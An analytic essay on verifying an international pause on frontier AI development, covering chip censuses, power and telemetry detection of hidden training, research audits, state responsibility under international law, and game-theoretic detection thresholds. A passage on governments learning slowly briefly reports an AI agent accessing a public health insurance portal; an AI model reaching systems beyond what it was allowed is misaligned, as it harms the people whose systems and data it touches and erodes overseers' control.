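This would prevent the growth in training hardware that drives Gan's result. It would also leave inspectors with fewer chips to watch over time, whereas the MIRI draft lets factories keep making AI chips under supervision. Specialised chips of this kind already exist, according to *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an essay by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday that Mint published in English. The chips' main commercial drawback is that the models built into them are quickly superseded, which would matter less during a pause. Researchers could still use training chips for declared work at internationally governed sites.

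The three professors, who belong to the group behind the working paper, claim that a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to train a model significantly beyond Astra. Fithian told Nautilus that Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. If "significantly beyond" means ten times as much compute, 100,000 of the same chips would need three to five years, and 300,000 would need 13 to 20 months. The claim is therefore reasonable for a violator that trains a much larger model with 2026 methods.

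The estimate is less reassuring about other breaches. A violator could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in a month with 1,000 H100s, or use less compute to improve an existing model for a narrower military purpose. The professors accept that training a small model on a single computer may be undetectable. Their estimate applies to projects that would advance the frontier of AI, which are also the most likely to produce a large strategic advantage.

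Better methods would gradually weaken the claim even for those projects. If a run needs 300,000 chips at the start of the pause and efficiency triples every year, it needs about 33,000 chips after two years, 1,200 after five, and five after ten. The last figure is not a reliable forecast, because efficiency might not keep rising that fast with so little hardware for research. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 each year instead, the run would still need about 40,000 chips after five years and 5,200 after ten. At that slower rate, satellites might still find the project halfway through the pause, but probably not at the end.

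Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient, and that violations could become easier to hide. They also make the pause conditional on a sufficiently complete census of existing training chips. Fithian adds that some of the verification tools are still in development. The proposal therefore avoids much of the difficulty with future chips but still depends on finding existing ones, at least until they wear out or their owners dismantle them.

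A large project would be easier to hide in the United States than in China. Fithian says that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites IFP estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.89 million for the United States. China also has foreign chips, and Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips in total to Chinese owners. A secret stock of 100,000 would be about 9 percent of these, but only about half a percent of the 19 million chips elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore need a much more accurate census in the United States than in China to find a stock that size.

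## Telling forbidden AI work from permitted work inside a company

A violator that can't hide a large data centre could use one that inspectors already know about. A lawful AI company may be the hardest place to find a breach, because the same chips, staff and software can do both permitted and forbidden work. Under the MIRI draft, for example, a company could get approval for a training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but not for one of 2 × 10^24. Both runs could use the same code on the same chips, and the forbidden one would take about twice as long.

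*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that inspectors at a declared site would need to establish both that the company's reports of its work are accurate and that the chips do nothing else. The second check is needed because a company could report all its ordinary work truthfully and leave out a single secret run.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Some of the evidence could come from the chips. Several leading AI chips already have confidential computing, a set of security features that keep data private during processing and let outsiders verify which software a chip is running. Baker and colleagues consider on-chip features the most revealing source of evidence, but inspectors would have to trust the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) points out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced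 chip without destroying it. A foreign inspector therefore couldn't rule out a hidden function.

Inspectors could also attach their own devices to the network cables between chips. The devices could compute a cryptographic commitment, a short string that works like a fingerprint of the data without revealing them. If the company later produced data with the same fingerprint, inspectors would know that it hadn't altered them. Harack and colleagues suggest that the company could then send the data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded, where software would check them against the rules and report only the result.

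Fingerprints would also let inspectors re-run samples of the work. The company would save the state of its model at regular intervals, and trusted chips would repeat the calculation for a few intervals chosen at random. If a share f of the intervals is false, the chance that k samples include at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 percent of the intervals are false, checking a random sample of 100 gives a 63 percent chance of catching the company, and checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance.

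Sampling can't expose work that the company never recorded. To find it, inspectors would compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in the same period. Suppose a company can account for 90 percent of the capacity of a site with 10,000 H100s over a month. The other 10 percent equals the capacity of 1,000 chips, which could pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Faults and idle time could also explain the gap, so inspectors would need to know how efficiently an honest company would have done the same work. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

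Limits on the links between chips would make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together repeatedly exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange is about 200 gigabytes, whereas a chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes. Over a link that carries one gigabit per second, each exchange would take about 27 minutes, and 100,000 exchanges would take five years. Chips that jointly run a large model still need fast links, so inspectors would have to allow fast links within small groups of chips and restrict the links between groups. The limits would work less well if developers learned to train with little communication. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to do this, and try to design checks that would still work.

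The two reports broadly agree about which methods are ready:

| Method | What exists | What is missing | Time needed, according to Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Confidential computing on some leading chips | Protection against attacks by a state | Several years for new features to spread |
| Devices on network cables | Mature networking and cryptography | Suitable devices, and software to analyse the traffic | Perhaps only several months to build and install |
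| Power meters and similar sensors | Early prototypes | Tamper-proof enclosures, and good estimates of normal power use | Perhaps only several months to build and install |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Long experience in other fields | Evidence of how well they would work | Comparatively little |

The "several months" covers only the devices. Harack and colleagues think rules on data-centre computing would be unverifiable if they took effect today, but verifiable after a few years of serious work. Those years would begin when governments started a serious programme, and Harack and colleagues stress political will above all other conditions. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the chip features and external devices until research has made substantial progress.

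### Prototype tests

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since tested some of these methods on real chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, they used nine built-in counters that measure things like temperature and power draw once a second. Across nine models of Nvidia chip, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, but it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would have about 300 wrongly flagged at any moment. The result also assumes that the company can't falsify the readings, and preventing that would require additional hardware protection.

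An external sensor doesn't depend on the company's readings. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy. Power draw dips briefly when the chip updates the model's parameters, which never happens in inference, so training is easiest to recognise at that point.

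Gargiulo and Kulp also tried disguising training as inference. The detection rate for the hardest disguise fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the AI model, but rose to at least 98 percent when they added a rule to detect the training update. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

In the newest test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), software was given a record of what permitted work looks like on one H200 chip and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the chip was idle for most of those hours and ran a model for less than half an hour, so the false-alarm rate in normal use could be much higher. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour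 at a site with 10,000 chips. Inspectors would need to look for patterns across chips, since a large training run should set off alarms on many at once.

An alarm from this system shows only that the chip is doing undeclared work, which might be a scientific simulation or an honest mistake. A more serious weakness is that inspectors have to record the permitted work on the company's own chips. If the company secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could classify training as normal and raise no alarm for it afterwards. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later run known examples of training to check that the monitor still detects them.

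Inspectors might also be able to monitor a whole site with one power meter. A large training run alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls regularly. In simulations for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. With the most effective disguise they tried, up to 13 percent of runs escaped detection for a day. In small-scale experiments, that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model. Nobody has yet tested the detection method at a working data centre.

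These results make it likely that inspectors could recognise ordinary training. They are weaker evidence that inspectors could recognise training that a government had spent years preparing to disguise, and the tests on real hardware used no more than eight chips at a time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, because developers increasingly improve results by using more compute when a model runs.

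### Research that needs little hardware

Meters and network devices are much less useful for detecting forbidden research. Peter Barnett studied the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that developing about half of them took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s undeclared, so a company could do much of its forbidden research on hardware that inspectors never saw. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so the company would eventually need more chips to find out which ones were worth using.

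*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods for verifying or supporting limits on AI research. Scher chose the most promising from a larger set, based on precedents, related fields and knowledge of how AI research works. The paper divides them into four groups and ranks the methods within each group, weighing likely effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy and the development still needed.

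| Group | Number of mechanisms | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Review of their code by AI | Secure workplaces without personal devices |
| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Restricting chips to approved models |
| Preventing the spread of dangerous AI and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Securing existing algorithms and data |

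The ranking is informal and leaves out the rejected options, so it is best read as one specialist's judgment. Scher also wrote, with three co-authors, the MIRI draft that serves as the paper's framework.

Whistleblowers rank first among ways to detect covert projects because relying on them requires no new technology and intrudes on few people. Scher's model for rewarding them is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families, which would matter most where the government was behind the project.

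In declared organisations, AI software could read all the code and report only possible violations, such as a new training method, so human inspectors wouldn't need to see the rest. But someone might trick the software, and inspectors would have to be sure that it had been given all the code.

Inspectors could catch a company that did its research in secret by reviewing its training runs for new methods. If its researchers discovered a better training method on a few hidden chips, they would want to use the company's large declared data centre to build a powerful model with it. Inspectors there would notice an unfamiliar method in the code. The company would therefore have little reason to do the secret research unless it also had a large secret data centre.

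Other mechanisms would invade privacy much more. Inspectors could put monitoring software on researchers' computers, search their homes and files under international warrants, or scan everything that people type into an AI model. Scher warns that a government could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Lie detectors are another option, though scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening.

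The paper treats covert state projects and established companies as separate threats, and assumes that the companies generally obey the law. A company that secretly worked for its government would combine the two threats.

### Auditors inside the company

Article VIII of the treaty text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers research on better methods for creating frontier models, training spread over many sites or ordinary computers, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. An international body would classify work in these areas as either controlled (allowed under monitoring) or banned. Each state would have to "prohibit and prevent" banned research by anyone in its territory, and couldn't fund that research or provide chips for it.

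Under Article IX of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It*, each state would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers and punish violations. The treaty's inspectors could interview people who had done restricted research or worked in related areas, and keep track of their jobs and whereabouts. They could also place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI research companies. American nuclear power stations have had resident inspectors since 1978, as Scher notes, but those inspectors work for the US government.

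The number of people to monitor may be manageable, since Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. A note to the treaty text cites David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. If many of the best researchers left their jobs at once, inspectors would have good reason to ask where they had gone. But researchers at a lawful company wouldn't need to leave to do forbidden work, and AI that could do the research itself would make tracking people less useful.

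AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that auditors could make a slowdown enforceable without any new technology. American and Chinese auditors would work inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read code, messages and records of computer use. The companies already keep most of these records. An auditor could ask why a team used so many chips one night and compare the answer with the team's messages.

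AI Frontiers' argument conflicts with Harack and colleagues' view that verification needs several years of preparation. They disagree mainly about how much secrecy states would give up. Harack and colleagues look for checks that could work even if states used AI for military and intelligence purposes and kept the details secret. AI Frontiers argues that rivals can already steal most of the companies' secrets, so inspections would reveal little more. That may be true of commercial methods, but a government would find it much harder to accept foreign auditors in a company that also worked for its intelligence agencies.

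Auditors would make it much riskier to run a forbidden project through a company's normal systems, but they would be less likely to notice a small group that used separate computers and kept its plans out of the company's messages. AI Frontiers relies on chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data to find hidden projects, but these all work poorly for detecting small sites.

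### Whether the state is responsible

When inspectors catch a company, other governments need to know whether its own government ordered the breach, tolerated it or didn't know. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. A private company's conduct doesn't normally count as an act of the state, even if the state owns the company. The main exceptions are these:

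- **Public authority (Article 5).** The law has given the company governmental powers, and it was using them at the time.
- **Instructions or control (Article 8).** The company acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- **Adoption (Article 11).** The state afterwards acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own.

Under Article 4, anything that officials, including city and provincial ones, do in their official role is an act of the state. Under Article 7, this is true even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders.

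International courts have set a high standard for control. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But the court didn't attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because it saw no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they took place. It did hold the United States responsible for its support for the rebels.

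Suppose inspectors discover 1,000 undeclared H100s in a lawful AI company's warehouse. The company has used them to post-train an old model beyond the permitted limit. The city sold the company cheap electricity, and the company can't explain where it got the chips.

The cheap power is weak evidence that the state was involved. The site uses about 1.3 megawatts, so a discount of three cents per kilowatt-hour would be worth about $340,000 a year, and cities offer similar discounts to attract ordinary employers. The chips would have cost about $31 million in 2025, and someone must have kept them out of the official records. The state's involvement would be hard to deny if their serial numbers were traced to an army research institute, but if they were traced to a bankrupt reseller, the company might have bought the chips on the black market.

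The legal result would depend on what else the inspectors could prove:

| What inspectors prove | Likely legal result under the treaty text |
|---|---|
| The city sold cheap power without knowing what it was for | The training is not an act of the state, though the state may have failed to prevent it |
| City officials knew about the project and warned it before inspections | The officials' help is an act of the state, even if the national government didn't know |
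| A ministry provided the chips for the project | The state broke the rule against helping banned work, but this alone doesn't prove that it controlled the project |
| A ministry told the company to train the model | The training itself is an act of the state |
| The government learns of the project, defends it as its own and keeps it running | The state has probably adopted the company's conduct |

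The duty to "prohibit and prevent" makes it harder for a government to avoid responsibility by blaming a company. Other states could argue that the government should have stopped the work, even without finding a secret order. A court would probably ask whether the government had taken reasonable steps, given what it knew or ought to have known. A government can choose to supervise its industry loosely and then truthfully say that it didn't know. One formal model treats loose supervision as a strategic choice.

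Circumstantial evidence can sometimes prove that a government knew about something. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ruled on a case in which British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters. The court said Albania's control of those waters didn't in itself prove that it knew about the mines. But Albania had watched the strait closely, and the court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania knowing. The same reasoning would be fairly strong against a government with a secret 130 MW data centre on its grid, but much weaker if the site were a warehouse using 1.3 MW.

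Governments can also be slow to learn what a company has done even when no state is hiding it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't receive a report until September. The incident affected a government system, whereas a secret training run might affect nobody outside the company. In three months, the 1,000 chips in the example could complete three runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

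A government can plausibly claim that it didn't know about a company's forbidden AI work for at least a few months after the work begins. Its response once inspectors tell it may be more informative. If it didn't know, it has good reason to seize the chips, let foreign inspectors question the staff and help trace the supplier. A government that had ordered the work might sacrifice the company to protect other projects, but it would find it harder to let inspectors trace the chips to their supplier.

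## How reliable detection must be to keep a ban in force

A government that could hide a forbidden project, or blame it on a company, would still have to decide whether the project was worth the risk. Inspectors can therefore deter a government without being certain to catch it. The chance of detection needed to deter it depends on what it would gain from the project, what it would lose if caught, and how much time it would need.

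### The detection threshold

Count keeping the ban as zero. A government that cheats gains G if nobody finds out in time, and loses L if somebody does. If the chance of detection is q, cheating is worth on average

(1 − q) × G − q × L

The government does better by complying when this is negative, which means

q > G / (G + L)

| Gain if undetected (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Detection needed to deter |
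|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 20 | 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |

The last row could describe a project that is nearly finished. If other countries have little time left to punish the violator, L falls from 5 to 1 and the threshold rises from 67 to 91 percent, although the prize is the same.

Gan gives an example with a much lower threshold. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, and a country that breaks out undetected gets 3.2. If its rival catches it in time, the rival resumes development and the violator gets 1.0. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses it 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it had misjudged the odds, would succeed 68 percent of the time.

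A country that wants protection as well as deterrence needs better detection. To keep a rival's chance of success below 10 percent, it needs a more than 90 percent chance of detecting a breach, whatever the payoffs. Allison and Herzog use a detection probability of about 90 percent in their nuclear model, to match the IAEA's target for detecting significant diversions of material.

The overall chance of detection may be much lower than the detection rates for some individual methods. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites and 90 percent of attempts to divert new chips, but only 40 percent of projects using old chips that a government hid before signing. A careful government would use the old chips, so its chance of being caught would be 40 percent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes this point in general terms, but notes that a violator might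 choose a riskier route if the safest one cost too much.

Covering the same route with several methods raises the chance of detection. If three independent methods each have a 30 percent chance of finding the old chips, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one will. This is why Scher and Thiergart think that incomplete methods could form an effective system. The gain is smaller when the methods fail for the same reasons. Satellite images and electricity records are both poor at finding small sites, so using both helps less than if they were independent.

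### Breakout time

Detection is only useful if it comes before the violator gains an advantage that others cannot undo. If inspectors have a 30 percent chance of finding a project each year and the violator needs three years to gain that advantage, the chance of finding it in time is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. That is just short of the 67 percent threshold in the example with G = 10 and L = 5. If the violator needs only one year, the chance is 30 percent.

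The next table turns this around and gives the yearly chance of detection that inspectors would need.

| Breakout time | To reach 67% overall | To reach 91% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% a year | 91% a year |
| 2 years | 42% | 70% |
| 3 years | 31% | 55% |
| 5 years | 20% | 38% |

The time governments take to respond shortens the period in which detection is useful. If they need a year to agree on a response and carry it out, they must detect a three-year project within its first two years. A 30 percent chance of detection each year then gives them a 51 percent chance of detecting it in time.

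The calculation also assumes that inspectors are as likely to find a hidden project in later years as in the first. In practice, a hiding place that worked last year will probably work again. Suppose half of all projects are easy to find, with a 50 percent chance of detection each year, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. The average chance in the first year is still 30 percent, but over three years inspectors find only 57 percent of the projects.

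Detection at the pace of past cases would be far too slow if the breakout time were short. In the German, Soviet and Iranian cases, proof came an average of 15 years after the project began. If the chance of detection were constant over time and the average wait were the same, inspectors would catch about 18 percent of projects within three years. Inspectors enforcing an AI ban would have much better access than the Allies or the IAEA had in those cases, and they would need it to detect projects in time.

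Breakout time may also shrink during a pause if countries keep adding chips, as they do in Gan's model. There, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of compliance. An alarm ten months into a breach would therefore come in time if the breach began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

Faster detection costs more, so the agreement in Gan's example eventually stops being worth the cost of monitoring. Both countries gain from it until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until at least month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. With a two-month delay in responding, the agreement would end in month 10.9. Closer rivals have even less time. At the start, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take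 about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. Gan also counts being overtaken as a serious loss in itself, although in the same calculations a leader that waited out the whole 36-month pause would fall behind for a time but still be first to develop AI better than the top human experts. The general warning is sound as long as training hardware keeps accumulating. A cap on chip production, which the MIRI draft allows, would remove much of the problem, though a violator could still shorten its breakout time by improving its methods.

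### RAND's two models

The threshold calculation takes G and L as given. RAND has two models of what determines these values in a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first, which is worth A to that country and B to the other. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is less than half. Accelerating pays, whatever the other country does, when

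(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16, and the outcome depends on whether the cost of catastrophe is above or below 16.

| Cost c | Both careful | Accelerating alone | Careful while the other accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whether its rival is careful (66 rather than 60) or accelerates (50 rather than 34). Both therefore end up with 50, although both could have had 60 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, each country does better by doing what it expects its rival to do. This is a coordination game, in which mutual care is stable once each country trusts the other to be careful.

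Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In the simplest version, each country sticks to one policy. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C the return in such a round when both are careful, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. Mutual care is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F

With c at 10, the second bracket is 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, a country must gain at least 0.67 more per round from taking care than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it must gain at least 6 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems close. Countries that can respond to each other's conduct may sustain it more easily, because each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates, but this threat depends on each country noticing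 when the other does so.

This model doesn't include a chance of detection, so it can't show how good inspectors must be. In the model, careful development still leads to AGI, whereas a ban would stop short of it. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments have the same information and judge the risks alike, and they list unequal payoffs, private information and additional countries as topics for later work. Unequal beliefs seem the most serious omission here. If one government thinks c is 30 and the other thinks it is 10, only the first can be trusted to keep the ban.

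RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Sytsma and Moon, 2026) includes cheating in its model of two rival states. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its AI industry, beyond what it needs for domestic reasons. The states then choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to comply, race openly or cheat secretly. Neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

Sytsma and Moon find that restraint depends on whether a government supervises its own companies, because a government that doesn't know what they are doing can't prove to others that they are complying. A government that supervises loosely so that it can deny responsibility for covertly helping companies also loses the means of reassuring its rivals. Two governments that both want restraint may still fail to achieve it if each doubts that the other will open its industry to scrutiny.

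In this model, fear of catastrophe deters some cheating because the cheater would share in the disaster. It does not deter a state that simply wants to build AGI first, so deterring that state requires detection. Detection deters less as AGI appears imminent, because too little time remains to punish anyone. The first table represents this as a fall in L from 5 to 1.

Sytsma and Moon recommend preparing rewards and penalties that would apply after AGI arrives, based on how each state behaved beforehand. A state that cheated might lose its share of the benefits. This could work if several countries still had bargaining power then. But a violator that had won a decisive advantage could ignore the penalty, so the idea is weakest in the case that most worries opponents of a ban. Their model, like the earlier one, is more useful for identifying what makes restraint easier or harder than for predicting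 whether two particular governments would manage it.

### Whether the main problem is trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma. They start by assuming, as people who want the United States to race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. If so, rivals might attack the project before it was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army would also endanger its owner if control failed, and whoever controlled it could take over the state. A rational government would therefore prefer that nobody built it.

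They call the result a trust dilemma and illustrate it with invented payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that is sure its rival will hold back has no reason to cheat, even if it would never be caught, because it would get 2 instead of 10. In the threshold formula, G is negative.

Verification then has to reassure a country that its rival isn't racing, and the reassurance can be quite weak. If t is the chance that the rival is holding back, restraint is worth 10t on average and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t). Restraint is better when t is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation.

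The low figure comes from the large gap between 10 and 2. In another of their examples, a government thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence, and so a 10 percent chance of disaster if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build the system, which it considers as bad as that disaster, so it goes ahead. To change that decision, inspections would have to convince it that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 percent, which is a much stricter test than 11 percent confidence in China's restraint.

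The disagreement with people who see a prisoner's dilemma is mostly about how dangerous success would be. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, raising c from 10 to 30 turned one game into the other. Katzke and Futerman also limit their argument to superintelligence and accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. A government that wanted only a better hacking system could reasonably expect to survive building one, so inspectors would still need to reach the detection threshold against it.

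### False alarms

Inspectors can detect more violations by treating more things as suspicious, but they will then accuse more innocent people. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that could contain a secret data centre, and one of them does. A screening method based on satellite images and electricity use flags the building with the data centre 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time.

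On average, the method flags 0.9 secret data centres and about 50 innocent buildings, so fewer than 2 percent of alarms are correct. It would still produce about 50 alarms if the country had no secret data centre, so the number of alarms is almost no help in telling whether the country is cheating.

The screening is still useful because it cuts the list from 1,000 buildings to about 51, and inspectors could visit all of those. If they had no right of entry, they could apply a second, independent test. If that test caught 90 percent of guilty buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent ones, a building flagged by both tests would have about a 62 percent chance of being guilty, but the overall chance of detecting a guilty building would fall to 81 percent.

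False accusations also weaken deterrence. If a country that keeps the ban still has a chance f of being punished by mistake, compliance is no longer worth zero but −f × L. The threshold becomes

q > (G + f × L) / (G + L)

With G at 10 and L at 5, a 10 percent chance of mistaken punishment raises the threshold from 67 to 70 percent, and a 30 percent chance raises it to 77 percent. False alarms could do more damage than this if Katzke and Futerman are right about trust, since one might persuade a government to race when nobody else was racing.

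How sure a government should be of a breach depends on how it plans to respond. Let W be the harm done by acting against an innocent country and H the harm that action would prevent if the country were guilty. Acting makes sense when the chance of guilt is above W / (W + H). If a missed breach would do 100 times as much harm as a needless inspection, a 1 percent suspicion justifies an inspection, so an alarm that is right 2 percent of the time is good enough. If a mistaken air strike would do as much harm as a missed breach, the attacker should be more than 50 percent sure.

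### What inspections give away

More inspections could resolve false alarms, but governments have often refused them. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to a War on the Rocks article about AI agreements, the two numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept and how much spying it feared, not a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

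The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare mainly because inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they help the other side in a war. For some weapons, no level of access meets both conditions.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later identified two features of a technology that make the conflict worse: its permitted and forbidden uses look alike, and it is built into the rest of the economy or the armed forces. A missile silo is easy to recognise and to separate from other facilities, but a fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

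A large group of AI chips is a visible industrial site, but it may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. According to War on the Rocks, a rival could use records of the chips' activity to learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. The rival could also keep the records and analyse them years later with better AI. Removing the sensitive details before the records leave the site would help, but it is not yet clear that this can be done securely against a state.

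Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they think a superintelligence project would look different from most civilian AI and wouldn't yet be part of the economy. Countries could also keep military AI out of the data centres that inspectors visit. Their argument is plausible for a project with 100,000 chips, but it fits the MIRI draft less well, since dozens of ordinary commercial models are already above the draft's training limit. A lower limit gives earlier warning but brings inspectors into more businesses with legitimate secrets.

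The openness that governments will accept therefore limits how reliable detection can be. If deterrence requires a 90 percent chance of detection and neither government will accept inspections that achieve more than 60 percent, the ban fails even though the technology for better detection exists. Gan's example includes a similar limit, but it is based only on the money spent on monitoring, not the secrets lost, so the real limit would be lower.

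### Responding to a breach

Everything so far assumes that a violator who is caught loses something. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes verification, which tells others what a country has done, from enforcement, which makes cheating less worthwhile. Research on AI agreements has concentrated on verification. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis at detection and leave the response open.

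Sanctions are the mildest and slowest response. They suit a breach that inspectors find early, when the violator still needs imported chips or equipment. A country that already has its hardware and expects to finish within a year might endure them. Unlike destroying its data centres, sanctions also give a violator a reason to stop, because it can hope to have them lifted.

Other states could deny a violator its lead by resuming development themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares chips that enforce an agreement's rules with chips that only report what they are doing. If a state secretly learned to disable the restrictions on self-enforcing chips, it could get well ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. With chips that only report, any state can leave the agreement at any time, but the others find out almost at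 once and can restart too. The violator's lead is then small, unless it can do something decisive within hours.

The threat to resume the race has to be believable. In Gan's example it is, because the strategic position that a country would recover is worth 1.2 and the added cost and danger come to 0.8. But when Gan uses the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather stay behind than restart the race. Its rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters a breach until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Supporters of a ban who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone face the same difficulty, because the more convinced they are, the less anyone will believe that they would respond to a breach by building it themselves.

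Countries that want to be able to restart AI development quickly must keep chips and skilled staff in reserve, but a violator needs the same resources for a fast breakout. Carrying out the threat to restart would itself end the ban, so the threat protects the agreement only if it is never used.

Sabotage stops a violator without starting a new race. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it as a way to manage competition where there is no ban. Under their scheme, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each power would disable any rival project that seemed likely to achieve dominance, using cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles.

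Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that saboteurs need the same information that inspectors find hard to get. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack a project that was only a national cloud service. They might also miss a breakthrough that came from a new method rather than more chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised many American officials and developers in January 2025. Spying to fill these gaps could provoke a crisis, since an agent who learns how far a project has got may also be stealing it. Each side also has a reason to strike first if it fears that the other is about to.

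The objection is strongest when there is no agreement. An attacker using the screening method in the earlier example would have 51 targets, about 50 of them innocent. Under a ban, inspectors could ask to see those buildings before anyone attacked them. A refusal would not prove guilt, since the building might hold ordinary military secrets, but it would justify pressure that a satellite image alone would not. Inspections make sabotage less likely to hit the wrong target, and a suspected country has a reason to let inspectors in if it might otherwise be sabotaged.

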